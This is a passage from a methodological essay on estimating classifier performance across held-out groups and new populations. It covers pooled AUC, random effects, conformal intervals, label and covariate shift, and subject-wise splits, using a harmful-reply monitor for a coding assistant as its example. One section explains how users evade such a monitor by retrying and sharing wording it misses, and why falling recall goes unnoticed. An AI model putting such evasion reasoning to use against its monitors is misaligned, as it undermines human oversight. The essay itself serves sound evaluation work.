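| Event and non-event from the same group | 9,099,900 | ½ |
| Event from B, non-event from A | 90,000 | 0 |

The total credit is 14,539,950 for 19,179,900 pairs, which gives a pooled AUC of 0.76. More than half of the pairs compare an event from A with a non-event from B, and the score ranks all of these correctly because A's prevalence is a hundred times B's. If both groups had the same prevalence, as the company's twelve datasets do, the pooled AUC would be 0.50 too. The effect could be large in a collection like Fomin's, where most datasets contain only one class.

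Pooled AUC is still the right measure for some uses, such as when a single team reviews the 10,000 highest-scoring cases from all groups. With the score above, the team reads all of group A and finds 1,000 of the 1,010 events, compared with about 505 if it picked cases at random. Knowing the group helps here, provided that one classifier scores all the groups and the mix of groups in use matches the mix in the test. A hospital that ranks only its own patients gains nothing from the same score, so it needs the within-group AUC. The company needs it too, because the coding assistant is a single new source.

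### Scores from different rounds

The score in that example came from one classifier. Leave-one-group-out validation trains a new classifier in each round, and pooling their scores can also make a good method look bad. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show this on a text-classification task in which 38 documents (2.5%) were events. They used four folds (the parts of the data that take turns as the test set). The AUCs in the four folds averaged 92% (96%, 91%, 94% and 87%), but when they merged the scores into a single ranking, the AUC was 80%.

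Each of the four classifiers ranked its own documents well, but two used noticeably different score ranges, so a merged ranking placed many non-events from one fold above events from another. Forman and Scholz split their documents at random, keeping the share of events equal in every fold. When whole groups differ in prevalence, leaving out a group rich in events causes a further distortion by lowering the prevalence in that round's training data.

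They advise computing AUC in each fold and averaging the results, and doing the same for other ranking measures, such as precision among the top 20 cases. Merging scores across folds makes sense only if the aim is also to penalise classifiers whose scores are not comparable between folds. Readers often cannot tell which method produced a published AUC. Version 3.6.1 of WEKA, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, merged scores in one interface and averaged fold AUCs in another.

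### Groups without events

As the first section showed, most groups of 5,000 replies from raw traffic will contain no harmful reply, so they have no AUC to average. Most of the other groups will contain exactly one, and their AUC is the share of harmless replies in the group that score lower than the harmful one.

Forman and Scholz warn that some software silently skips folds without events, while other software scores them as zero. A score of zero makes no sense here for an AUC, because it would mean that the classifier ranked every event below every non-event. Skipping these folds changes the estimand to performance on groups with at least one event, which tend to be larger or to have a higher prevalence.

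They measured the effect of such choices on the *F-measure*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In one task with 16 events, the classifier flagged nothing in one of four folds, so precision there was undefined. The average F-measure was 67% when that fold was scored as zero and 89% when it was left out. Calculating a single F-measure from the true positives, false positives and false negatives summed over all four folds gave 77%. In simulations with a known true value, summing the counts was almost unbiased, while leaving out undefined folds biased the result upwards.

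The engineers can compute AUC in a similar way, by counting the correctly ordered pairs inside each group, adding these counts over all groups, and dividing by the total number of within-group pairs. Each pair then compares scores from the same classifier, and a group without events adds nothing to either total. But groups with many events dominate the result, so it no longer describes a typical new group.

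The usual remedy is to stratify, giving every fold the same share of events. Wilimitis and Walsh consider this necessary when classes are highly imbalanced. If groups have to stay whole, though, the engineers can only approximate equal shares by putting several groups into each fold. Each round then trains on fewer groups, and each fold's AUC again includes pairs in which the event and the non-event come from different groups.

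A group without events can still be used to estimate the false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, 5,000 harmless replies produce about 50 false alarms, enough to show whether the group is much worse than the others. The company may therefore do better to report each group's false-positive rate separately, and estimate recall from the groups that have events, than to look for an AUC that includes every group.

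### The average group and the next group

Suppose ten groups have a mean within-group AUC of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each group is so large that its own measurement error is negligible. If the AUCs follow a bell curve and the rounds are independent, the 95% interval for the mean is

0.85 ± 2.26 × 0.05 / √10, or 0.81 to 0.89

where 2.26 is the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution for ten observations. The mean describes the whole population of groups. A single new group also departs from the mean, so the interval that should contain its AUC is much wider:

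0.85 ± 2.26 × 0.05 × √(1 + 1/10), or 0.73 to 0.97

With a hundred groups and the same standard deviation, the interval for the mean would shrink to between 0.84 and 0.86. The interval for a new group would still run from 0.75 to 0.95, because it reflects real differences between groups. A developer who reports only "0.85 (0.81 to 0.89)" gives the wrong interval to a hospital about to adopt the classifier, where an AUC of 0.75 would be unremarkable.

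Even the narrower interval is only approximate, because the rounds are not independent. With twelve datasets, any two rounds share ten of their eleven training datasets, and each trains on the dataset that the other tests on. Geras and Sutton prove that no unbiased estimator of the variance exists in this situation, because the covariance between two rounds cannot be separated from the product of their average errors using only one run. Estimators borrowed from ordinary cross-validation performed extremely poorly, and some would not converge to the true variance even with unlimited data. Geras and Sutton offer better estimators, but these also have some bias.

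### Random effects on the logit scale

A bell curve can give impossible values when the mean AUC is close to 1. Ten groups with a mean AUC of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.03 would give an interval for a new group of 0.88 to 1.02, although no AUC can exceed 1. Statisticians therefore often calculate the interval using the *logit*, ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)], which has no upper or lower limit, and then convert it back to AUC. This gives an interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.99. For the groups with a mean of 0.85, the interval becomes roughly 0.69 to 0.93, so a new group's AUC can fall further below the mean than it can rise above it.

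A *random-effects model* also takes account of the measurement error inside each group. It has two layers:

- The true logit of group *i*, *θᵢ*, comes from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*.
- The measured logit of group *i* comes from a bell curve with mean *θᵢ* and standard deviation *sᵢ*, which depends mostly on the number of events in the group.

The model estimates *μ* as an average in which each group has weight 1/(*τ*² + *sᵢ*²), so a group with three events gets less weight than one with three hundred. The interval for a new group's true logit is *μ* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of *μ* and *t* is the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution.

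Separating real differences between groups from sampling noise is particularly important when events are rare. If the scores of events and non-events are normally distributed with equal variance and the true AUC is 0.85, the AUC estimate from a group with ten events has a standard error of about 0.06 on the original scale, however many non-events the group has. Estimates from groups with the same true AUC would then have a standard deviation of about 0.06 by chance alone, and a naive interval would include this noise as if it were variation between groups. A study with few groups may also miss real variation. If ten groups have an observed standard deviation of 0.05, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.034 to 0.091. The multiplier partly allows for this uncertainty, but only if the group values are normally distributed, which ten groups are too few to verify.

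### Intervals without a bell curve

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, assume only exchangeability, rather than a normal distribution. Their simplest result concerns *n* exchangeable numbers and one more from the same source. When the *n* numbers are sorted in ascending order, the new number lies between those at positions (*n* + 1)*α*/2, rounded down, and (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*/2), rounded up, with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. If *n* is below 39, the lower position for a 95% interval rounds down to 0, and the interval covers every possible value.

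When this is applied to one AUC per group, a 95% interval without further assumptions requires 39 groups and runs from the lowest AUC to the highest. With ten groups, that range is only about an 82% interval. A one-sided bound needs fewer groups. If the coding assistant and the other twelve sources are exchangeable, the chance that its AUC will be lower than all of theirs is at most 1 in 13, or about 8%. This reasoning strictly requires that a single classifier, trained on other data, produced all the AUCs, so it is approximate for leave-one-group-out results.

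Dunn and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues, instead mainly seek an interval for the outcome of one new case from a new group. Lee and colleagues train a model on some of the groups and use the remaining *K*₁ groups for calibration. They give each calibration group a weight of 1/(*K*₁ + 1), divided equally among its cases, and give the same weight to the unseen group, whose errors they treat as infinitely large. The resulting interval contains the new outcome with a probability of at least 1 − *α* and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − *α* + 2/(*K*₁ + 1). Neither limit depends on the number of cases per group. In their simulations with a target of 80%, coverage was 85.5% with 20 groups of two cases and 81.3% with 100 groups of five.

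The company could use this method to choose a threshold by taking only the harmful replies and treating a low monitor score as a large error. The threshold would then flag a harmful reply from a new source with a probability of at least 90%. With six calibration datasets, however, the unseen source's share is one in seven, or 14%. This is more than the 10% of misses the company allows, so only a threshold that flags everything meets the target. A usable threshold requires nine calibration datasets, which leaves three for training.

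Even then, the 90% is an average over sources. It would hold if the monitor caught every harmful reply in nine sources out of ten and none in the tenth. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) aim for a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the method covers at least a share 1 − *α* of the cases in the new group. To get this guarantee, the company would find the threshold that flags slightly more than 90% of the harmful replies in each of the nine calibration datasets, then use the lowest of the nine thresholds. With probability at least 90%, recall on a new exchangeable source would then be at least 90%. However, this threshold suits the most difficult dataset and may raise many false alarms on the others.

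Duchi and colleagues also have a version that leaves out one group at a time, so every group is still used for training. To keep the guarantee, it must account for the lowest and highest predictions across all the models trained this way. In their experiments on chemical sensors and species classification, it tended to give narrower results than the split version when there were few groups and wider ones when there were many. Both versions could be overcautious.

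A small labelled sample from the new group can reduce that caution. The method of Lee and colleagues cannot use such a sample, and with ten calibration groups and a target of 90%, it has to take the 99th percentile of the observed errors. Mallick and colleagues use half of the sample to adjust the model to the group and the other half, alongside the other groups, for calibration. They prove that the guarantee of at least 1 − *α* still holds. For rare events, the sample helps mostly with false alarms. The first 1,000 replies from the coding assistant would have about a 90% chance of containing no harmful reply, so a developer would learn a good deal about the monitor's false-positive rate there and almost nothing about its recall.

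## When results from held-out groups carry over to a new population

Harmful replies are much rarer in the coding assistant's traffic than in the twelve datasets, so the company cannot treat the assistant as another draw from the same population. Some results can still carry over if part of the relationship between a reply's features and its harmfulness is the same in both, and the part that is the same determines which results carry over.

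Write *X* for the features of a case, meaning everything the classifier sees, and *Y* for its class. Distribution shifts then fall into three standard types:

- In a *covariate shift*, the mix of features changes, but the probability of *Y* given *X* stays fixed. Two replies with the same features are equally likely to be harmful in both populations.
- In a *label shift*, prevalence changes, but the distribution of *X* given *Y* stays fixed. Harmful replies look like the harmful replies in the test, and harmless ones look like the harmless ones.
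- In a *concept shift*, neither stays fixed. This happens, for example, if the company widens its definition of a harmful reply.

| Result | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Can change | Survives | No guarantee |
| Recall and false-positive rate | Can change | Survive | No guarantee |
| Precision | Can change | Changes with prevalence | No guarantee |
| Calibration | Survives if every kind of case had the right score | Fails, but a formula can repair it | No guarantee |

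*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves the two positive results. The proof for label shift uses the fact that recall depends only on the scores of events, and the false-positive rate only on the scores of non-events. If neither distribution of scores changes, each threshold keeps the same recall and false-positive rate, so the ROC curve stays the same.

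Calibration holds after a covariate shift under stricter conditions. The score must equal the true risk for every kind of case, and the new population must not contain kinds that were absent before. A monitor can be right on average and still fail the first condition. Suppose it gives a score of 10% to two equally common kinds of reply, but 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second are harmful. In a population that has only the first kind, 1% of the replies with that score are harmful.

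### Case mix

Medical researchers call the composition of a patient population its *case mix*. A change in case mix can lower the AUC of a model that makes no errors at all. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score divides a hospital's patients into three equally common risk levels:

| Risk | Patients | Events | Non-events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
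| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The 1,110 events and 28,890 non-events form about 32.1 million pairs. With half credit for ties, the score orders 25.9 million of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.81. A clinic that sees only the two lower levels, again in equal numbers, has 110 events and 19,890 non-events. The model still gives every patient there exactly the right risk, but the AUC is only 0.71 because the clinic lacks the patients whose events were easiest to rank.

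The same threshold also gives a different operating point in each place. At the hospital, flagging everyone with a risk of at least 1% gives a recall of 99%, a false-positive rate of 65% and a precision of 5.5%. At the clinic, recall is 91%, the false-positive rate is 50% and precision is 1%. Precision equals the average risk of the flagged patients, so the clinic could have predicted its precision from unlabelled scores if it had reason to trust the calibration. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) suggests reading the AUC of such models as a measure of how widely risk is spread in the population.

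Van Amsterdam uses causal direction to predict which kind of shift to expect. Prognostic models usually predict an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. If two clinics differ in their patients' ages but the same causes produce the same risk, the result is a covariate shift. Diagnostic models usually predict a cause from its effects, such as a present heart attack from chest pain. If heart attacks are more common in one clinic but produce the same symptoms, the result is a label shift. AUC should therefore be more stable for diagnostic models.

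Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). That agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration. Real diagnostic models also mix predictors that can contribute to a disease, such as age, with predictors that result from it, such as fever. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (Fehr and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulated interventions changed AUC only slightly, and that the changes did not consistently favour either kind of predictor.

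For a monitor, the causal direction depends on how an event is defined. If an event is a request from someone who intends harm, the intention comes before the text, and label shift is a reasonable first guess. If an event is a reply with usable attack instructions, the text determines the class, which suggests covariate shift. The company uses the second kind of definition, so it has less reason to expect a stable AUC.

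### Judging how new a test population was

An AUC from a new hospital means little until we know how much its patients differ from those used to develop the model. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose measuring this difference with a *membership model*, a classifier that predicts from a patient's characteristics and outcome whether the patient belongs to the development or validation sample. If the membership model's AUC is close to 0.5, the two samples are nearly alike, and the validation shows only that the result is reproducible. If it is much higher, the validation tests whether the original model is transportable to a different population.

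They also compare the spread of the model's scores (on the logit scale) in the two samples. Where the spread is wider, the model should discriminate better even if it is no better a model. They applied both tools to a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg:

| Sample | Patients | With thrombosis | AUC of membership model | AUC of thrombosis model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
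| Validation 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The thrombosis model had its lowest AUC in the validation sample that most resembled its development sample. Its AUC was higher in the other two because their scores were more widely spread. Those two samples are better evidence that the model works elsewhere, since they differed more from the development sample. But a high AUC did not guarantee accurate risk predictions. In validation 3, where the AUC was highest, the predicted risks were too low, and Debray and colleagues had to adjust the model.

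The engineers could train a membership model to tell replies in the twelve datasets from the coding assistant's replies, leaving out the outcome because they don't know it for the assistant. But a good text classifier might separate the two perfectly by their formatting, even if formatting has no effect on the monitor. Debray and colleagues concede that the method depends heavily on the variables included and can overfit. The engineers should look mainly for features on which the size of the monitor's errors depends. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) call these *prediction error modifiers* in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. Session length may well be such a feature.

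### Reweighting the AUC

If the engineers know which features matter, they can give more weight to test cases that resemble the target population. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, do this for AUC, using labelled cases from a source population and unlabelled ones from the target. They applied it to a lung cancer model developed on data from a screening trial, to estimate its AUC in a nationally representative population. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, extend the method to several sources. With half credit for ties, their weighted estimate is

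AUC in target = Σ *w*(*Xᵢ*) *w*(*Xⱼ*) *C*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*(*Xᵢ*) *w*(*Xⱼ*)

Both sums run over all pairs of a labelled event *i* and a labelled non-event *j*. *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event scores higher, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*(*x*) is the probability that a case with features *x* comes from the target, divided by the probability that it comes from a source. Both probabilities come from a membership model that does not use the outcome.

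In the hospital example, patients at the two lower risk levels get equal weights, and patients at 10% risk get a weight of zero because the clinic has none. Applying these weights changes the AUC from the hospital's 0.81 to the clinic's 0.71. The hospital's AUC cannot be calculated from the clinic's data in the same way, because the clinic has no patients at 10% risk to weight. The method therefore needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case in the target population also occurs among the labelled cases. With several sources, each kind needs to occur in at least one of them.

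Test data can overlap with the new population and still provide very little evidence about it. Suppose only 40 of the 12,000 harmful replies in the company's datasets come from long sessions like the assistant's. If each of these has a weight of 200 and each of the others has a weight of 0.1, the 40 replies carry 87% of the total weight. The effective sample size, by a standard measure, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is 53. The standard error of an estimated recall of 83% rises from 0.3 to about 5 percentage points, and one more miss among the 40 lowers the estimate by 2 points.

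The weights may also be wrong. The reweighted estimate can perform poorly if the model behind the weights does, according to *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022). One can instead predict each target case's probability of being an event and calculate the AUC from those predictions. Steingrimsson and colleagues combine the two approaches in a "doubly robust" estimator, which converges to the right answer if either model is correct, though this isn't guaranteed if both are wrong. In the related problem of estimating treatment effects, *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) notes that doubly robust estimators can perform worse than simpler ones when the weights are highly variable and the outcome model is wrong.

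All of this assumes a covariate shift, which is doubtful because the compilers of the twelve datasets chose equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. A reply whose features leave some doubt about whether it is harmful is therefore much more likely to be harmful in a dataset than in ordinary traffic. Steingrimsson and colleagues relax the assumption with an *exponential tilt*, which multiplies the odds of an event by the same factor whatever the features. If the prevalence in the target is known, the engineers can choose the factor that makes the average probability there match it. The tilt allows both the mix of features and the odds to change, but it still assumes that a single factor applies everywhere.

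### Correcting for a changed prevalence

In a pure label shift, AUC needs no correction, but the scores lose their meaning as probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, explain how to restore it without retraining. For two classes, their formula amounts to

new odds = old odds × [*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the prevalence in training and *p*′ the prevalence in use. A monitor trained on half-harmful data may give a reply a 99% probability of being harmful, which is odds of 99 to 1. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. For a corrected probability of 50%, the original score has to be 99.99%. The correction leaves the order of the scores alone, so it adds no ability to separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

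If the new prevalence is unknown, label shift also makes it possible to estimate it without labels. The share of cases flagged, *q*, equals recall × *p*′ + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*′). Solving for *p*′ gives

*p*′ = (*q* − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that a method of this kind converges to the true prevalence even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. The method requires an invertible table of predicted against true classes, which for two classes means that recall must differ from the false-positive rate. Saerens and colleagues prefer an iterative method. It corrects the scores using an initial estimate of prevalence, averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate, and repeats this until the estimate stabilizes.

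In their simulation, a neural network was trained on classes of equal size and tested on sets of 1,000 cases. When the true prevalence was 10%, the iterative method's estimate averaged 14.7%, and the estimate from the formula above averaged 18.1%. Although the iterative estimate was too high, correcting with it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true prevalence.

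For rare events, an error of that size would ruin the estimate. Suppose the assistant's true false-positive rate is 1.1% instead of the 1% measured on the datasets. The monitor then flags 11,082 of a million replies, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.13%, thirteen times the true value. If the true rate is 0.9%, the estimate is negative. Sampling error alone is almost as large as these differences, since the rate measured on 12,000 harmless test replies has a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. The company would have to estimate prevalence another way, for example by labelling a large sample of traffic.

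Label shift also assumes that the mix of harmless replies stays the same. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of harmless replies about computer security and 0.2% of other harmless replies. Its false-positive rate is 1% if security makes up a sixth of harmless replies, but 2.6% if it makes up half, as it might in a coding product. The weekly false alarms rise from 9,999 to about 26,000, although no reply has become harder to classify. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a correction that divides each class into unknown subclasses, assumes that only their shares change, and estimates the new shares from unlabelled data.

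The choice of assumption can matter more than any measurement. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) includes code that calculates precision in a target population under three rival assumptions. Applied to the company's monitor, with its recall of 83% and false-positive rate of 1% on half-harmful data, they give these results for a prevalence of one in 10,000:

| What carries over | Precision in use |
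|---|---|
| Precision, and the share of unflagged cases that are non-events | 98.8% |
| Recall and false-positive rate | 0.8% |
| The causal structure, with the odds of each component changed by one common factor | About 9% |

Knowing the prevalence rules out the precision estimate of 98.8%. On the datasets, 15% of unflagged replies are harmful, which cannot hold in a population where only 0.01% of all replies are harmful. But knowing the prevalence is not enough to choose between the estimates of 0.8% and 9%, which mean roughly 120 and 10 false alarms for each harmful reply flagged.

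### Many small random shifts

Covariate shift and label shift each assume that one conditional distribution stays fixed. But between two hospitals or two shops, small differences in staff, customers and record-keeping may slightly change every part of the distribution. Some methods guard against the worst possible change. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, think this is often too cautious and treat the changes as random. Their model divides the target population into *m* small cells. For each site, it multiplies every cell's probability by a random weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

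Their main theorem is that, when *m* is large and each site has far more cases than there are cells, the average of any quantity at a site is approximately normally distributed around its average in the target. The standard deviation of this distribution is *s* times the quantity's standard deviation among cases in the target. *s* depends on the weights and on *m* but is the same for every quantity, so researchers can estimate it from features they observe everywhere and apply it to outcomes they have not observed.

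The model is also a reason to weight whole datasets instead of single cases. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained a program on Californian census data to predict incomes in Texas, then added more and more data from Puerto Rico. The error eventually rose both when all cases counted equally and when each case had its own importance weight. It stayed low when each dataset had a single weight, chosen so that the mixture matched the shares of about 500 occupations in Texas.

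*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) provides further evidence, from studies that estimate the same effect at several sites. Differences in observed features did not fully explain why the results varied, so intervals that assumed only a covariate shift (a change in the distribution of features) missed the true effect too often. But the size of the shift in features helped to bound the shift in outcomes, and intervals based on that bound contained the true effect as often as intended. This result is about average effects and does not directly apply to a classifier's recall.

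The theorem implies that recall on rare events can vary much more between sites than other rates do. Suppose *s* is 0.002, so that a feature shared by half of all cases typically varies by only 0.1 percentage points between sites. The standard deviation between sites is then 0.02 points for the monitor's 1% false-positive rate, but 7.5 points for its recall. Recall varies more because it depends on only one case in 10,000, so a few cells can change it noticeably. Two products could look almost identical in their traffic and false alarms but differ greatly in the share of harmful replies the monitor catches.

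The recall figure is shaky because the normal approximation only works when the events are spread over many cells. A more basic objection is that many differences between populations are systematic rather than random. A coding assistant handles more code than a general chatbot, for example, and collecting more samples of either will not remove that difference. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) combines a systematic shift, which researchers can learn from the features, with a random disturbance around it, and suggests that many applications will involve both. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) keeps the features fixed and lets only the outcome given the features vary at random, with the deviations cancelling out over many sites.

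The random model can be partly tested against data. Jeong and Rothenhäusler plot the standardised differences between two sites for many features and check whether they follow a bell curve. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses the same kind of check to compare stores. A good fit supports the model for the plotted features, but applying the same *s* to harmful replies remains an assumption. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes one of the model's assumptions as strong and cites replication studies to support it.

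### What the company can check without labels

The company does not need every result to carry over. To predict false alarms, it needs the assistant's harmless replies to score like those in the test. To predict the number of harmful replies caught, it needs the same for harmful replies, as well as an estimate of prevalence. The conditions differ greatly in how far unlabelled traffic can test them:

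| Condition | What unlabelled traffic from the assistant can settle |
|---|---|
| The datasets cover every kind of reply in the traffic | Most of it: a membership model or extreme weights expose gaps in the measured features |
| Harmless replies score as they did in the test | Almost all of it, because nearly all traffic is harmless |
| Harmful replies score as they did in the test | Almost nothing, because they are too few to affect the overall distribution |
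| Replies with the same features are equally likely to be harmful | Nothing |
| Prevalence is known | Very little when events are much rarer than false alarms |
| "Harmful" means the same thing | Nothing, though the company can compare labelling rules |
| Users do not react to the monitor | Nothing before launch |

When events are rare, the false-positive rate is easy to check. If the monitor flags 10,082 replies out of a million, and no more than about 100 of the million are harmful, then between about 9,982 and 10,082 of the alarms are false. The company therefore knows its false-positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points before anyone has read a reply, but recall could still be anywhere from zero to 100%.

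No amount of unlabelled data can show that replies with the same features are equally likely to be harmful in both populations. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues call this assumption untestable when outcomes are missing from the target data, and recommend calculating how the result changes if the assumption is wrong. For instance, the engineers could report recall for several values of the exponential tilt instead of just one.

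The engineers can partly test the assumptions by reweighting each dataset separately to resemble the assistant and estimating recall from each. If all the assumptions hold, the twelve estimates should agree apart from sampling error. In their work on meta-analysis, Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that disagreement proves at least one assumption wrong without identifying it, and that the assumptions can still be wrong when the estimates agree, since all twelve datasets may differ from the assistant in the same way.

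Similar results across datasets are also stronger evidence when the datasets differ. Van Amsterdam argues that a stable AUC is more reassuring when calibration varies between the test groups than when both are stable, because stability in both suggests that the groups are too alike for the test to be informative. Half the examples in each of the company's twelve datasets are harmful, so the results cannot show whether AUC stays stable when prevalence changes.

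The held-out groups must also differ from the rest in the same way that the target population does. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* gives the example of a model for hospital patients in Manchester. Using it in other British hospitals stays within the larger population of hospital patients, but using it in general practice takes it to a different population. Studies often leave the intended transfer unclear. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* examined 90 published validation studies and found that about a third of the quantities they directly estimated were only vaguely defined.

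### When people adapt to the classifier

All the methods above assume that the classifier doesn't affect the target population. But once a monitor blocks replies, the people who wanted them have a reason to write differently. In van Amsterdam's terms, the new environment then changes the effect (the text) as well as the cause (the user's intention), so a user with the same intention writes a different text. In that case, neither the distribution of text given intention nor that of intention given text carries over, and tests from earlier environments no longer determine AUC or calibration in the new one.

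The change is also partly a response to the monitor. Suppose the monitor has an independent 83% chance of catching each harmful attempt. Someone who tries five times has a 61% chance of getting at least one harmful reply past it. People who succeed will reuse the wording that worked and may share it, so more of the harmful requests will use wording the monitor tends to miss. Honest users adapt too, for example by avoiding words that got their earlier requests blocked, which changes the false-positive rate.

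Leaving out one dataset at a time cannot reproduce this process if all twelve datasets predate the monitor. A dataset of attempts to evade an earlier monitor would come closer, but the people who wrote it adapted to the earlier monitor's weaknesses, not the new one's.

The company also wouldn't notice the change from its alarms. If recall fell from 83% to 10%, the number of weekly alarms would drop from 10,082 to 10,009, but chance alone moves it by about 100 from week to week. The 90 missed harmful replies would be among 989,991 unflagged ones, so a reviewer checking unflagged replies at random would read about 11,000 for each harmful one found.

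## What simulations and re-split datasets show

The company can't check its estimates against the truth, because nobody knows which of the coding assistant's replies the monitor will miss. Researchers who simulate data do know the right answer, because they wrote the program that generates it. They can also split one real dataset in several ways and compare the results. Both methods are good at exposing a bad split but less informative about new populations, because the cases usually all come from a single source.

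### Splitting by record and by person

Saeb and colleagues, whose four imaginary walkers appeared in the first section, used both methods. In their simulation, each subject has 100 records with ten features, and each feature is a sum:

feature = *a* × disease + *b* × person + *c* × record + a small term common to everyone

*Disease* is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy subjects. *Person* is a random number drawn once per subject, and *record* is a random number drawn for each record. Saeb and colleagues fixed *a* at 0.5, varied *b* and *c* between 0 and 2, and simulated between 4 and 32 subjects, half of them ill. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and compared the error under each split with the true error, which they measured on ten new simulated subjects.

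The formula explains why the splits give different error rates. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 0, all of a subject's records are identical. A record-wise split then puts copies of the test records in the training data, and the measured error is practically zero. On new subjects, even a classifier that used the exact disease effect would be wrong 21% of the time.

Overall, splitting by subject gave error estimates close to the true error, while splitting by record gave estimates that were far too low. The gap narrowed but did not close as the number of subjects grew, because it is harder for a random forest to recognise one person among 32 than among 4.

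The real data came from smartphones that 30 people carried while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. A random forest identified the activity from 2.56 seconds of movement. When trained on one person and tested on another, it misclassified 27% of the records. With all 30 people, the error fell to 9% with two folds and about 7% when one person was left out at a time. Under a record-wise split, the error was about 2% even with two people and hardly changed with more people or folds, so a developer who saw only that result would conclude that two people were enough.

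All 30 people did all six activities, so recognising a person could not reveal the activity. The forest presumably gained from training on examples of how that person walks or sits. In a diagnosis task, each person usually belongs to one class, so recognising the person is enough to predict the class, and the bias could well be larger.

Saeb and colleagues screened 200 papers to find out how common record-wise splits were, and kept 62 that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors. Of these, 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13% for subject-wise ones. The papers covered different conditions and sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited both kinds of paper about equally often, with medians of 9 and 10.5 citations.

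### What the split cannot fix

Little accepted that the two splits give different results but suggested another cause. Removing all of one person's records may also remove a pattern that nobody else in the study shows, so the classifier does worse because it has less to learn from. He also noted that the evidence was indirect, because Saeb and colleagues compared error rates without testing whether the data in published studies violated the assumptions behind either split.

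In the simulation, a shortage of training data can't explain the higher subject-wise error, because that error was close to the error on new subjects. But the simulated subjects are independent draws from a single population, the assumption Little questions. His objection is also weaker when the classifier is meant for new people. A future patient with an unusual gait will be missing from the training data too, so users will experience the higher error.

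His earlier example of a classifier that detects age instead of illness is harder to answer, and Saeb and colleagues do not address it in their reply.

Varoquaux, who also contributed to the exchange, describes a check used in a study on predicting age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so the researchers tested the predictor on a subset in which age and movement were uncorrelated. The company could likewise test its monitor on harmful and harmless replies of matching length. Varoquaux warns against restricting the training data in the same way, because the predictor would have fewer cases to learn from and movement would easily distort its predictions.

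Little advises trying both splits and treating an unexpected difference as a sign that the classifier may be relying on identity. Saeb and colleagues object more strongly to validating diagnostic tools record-wise, and say they would like to short the stock of any start-up that insists on it.

### Which classifiers gain from a record-wise split

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, compared ten classifiers on 623 hops by 72 people who had had a knee ligament reconstructed. The task was to tell from someone's movements whether they feared another injury. Half of the people did, so events were not rare, and the measure was accuracy rather than AUC. Five of the classifiers show the pattern:

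| Classifier | Accuracy, record-wise split | Accuracy, one person left out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

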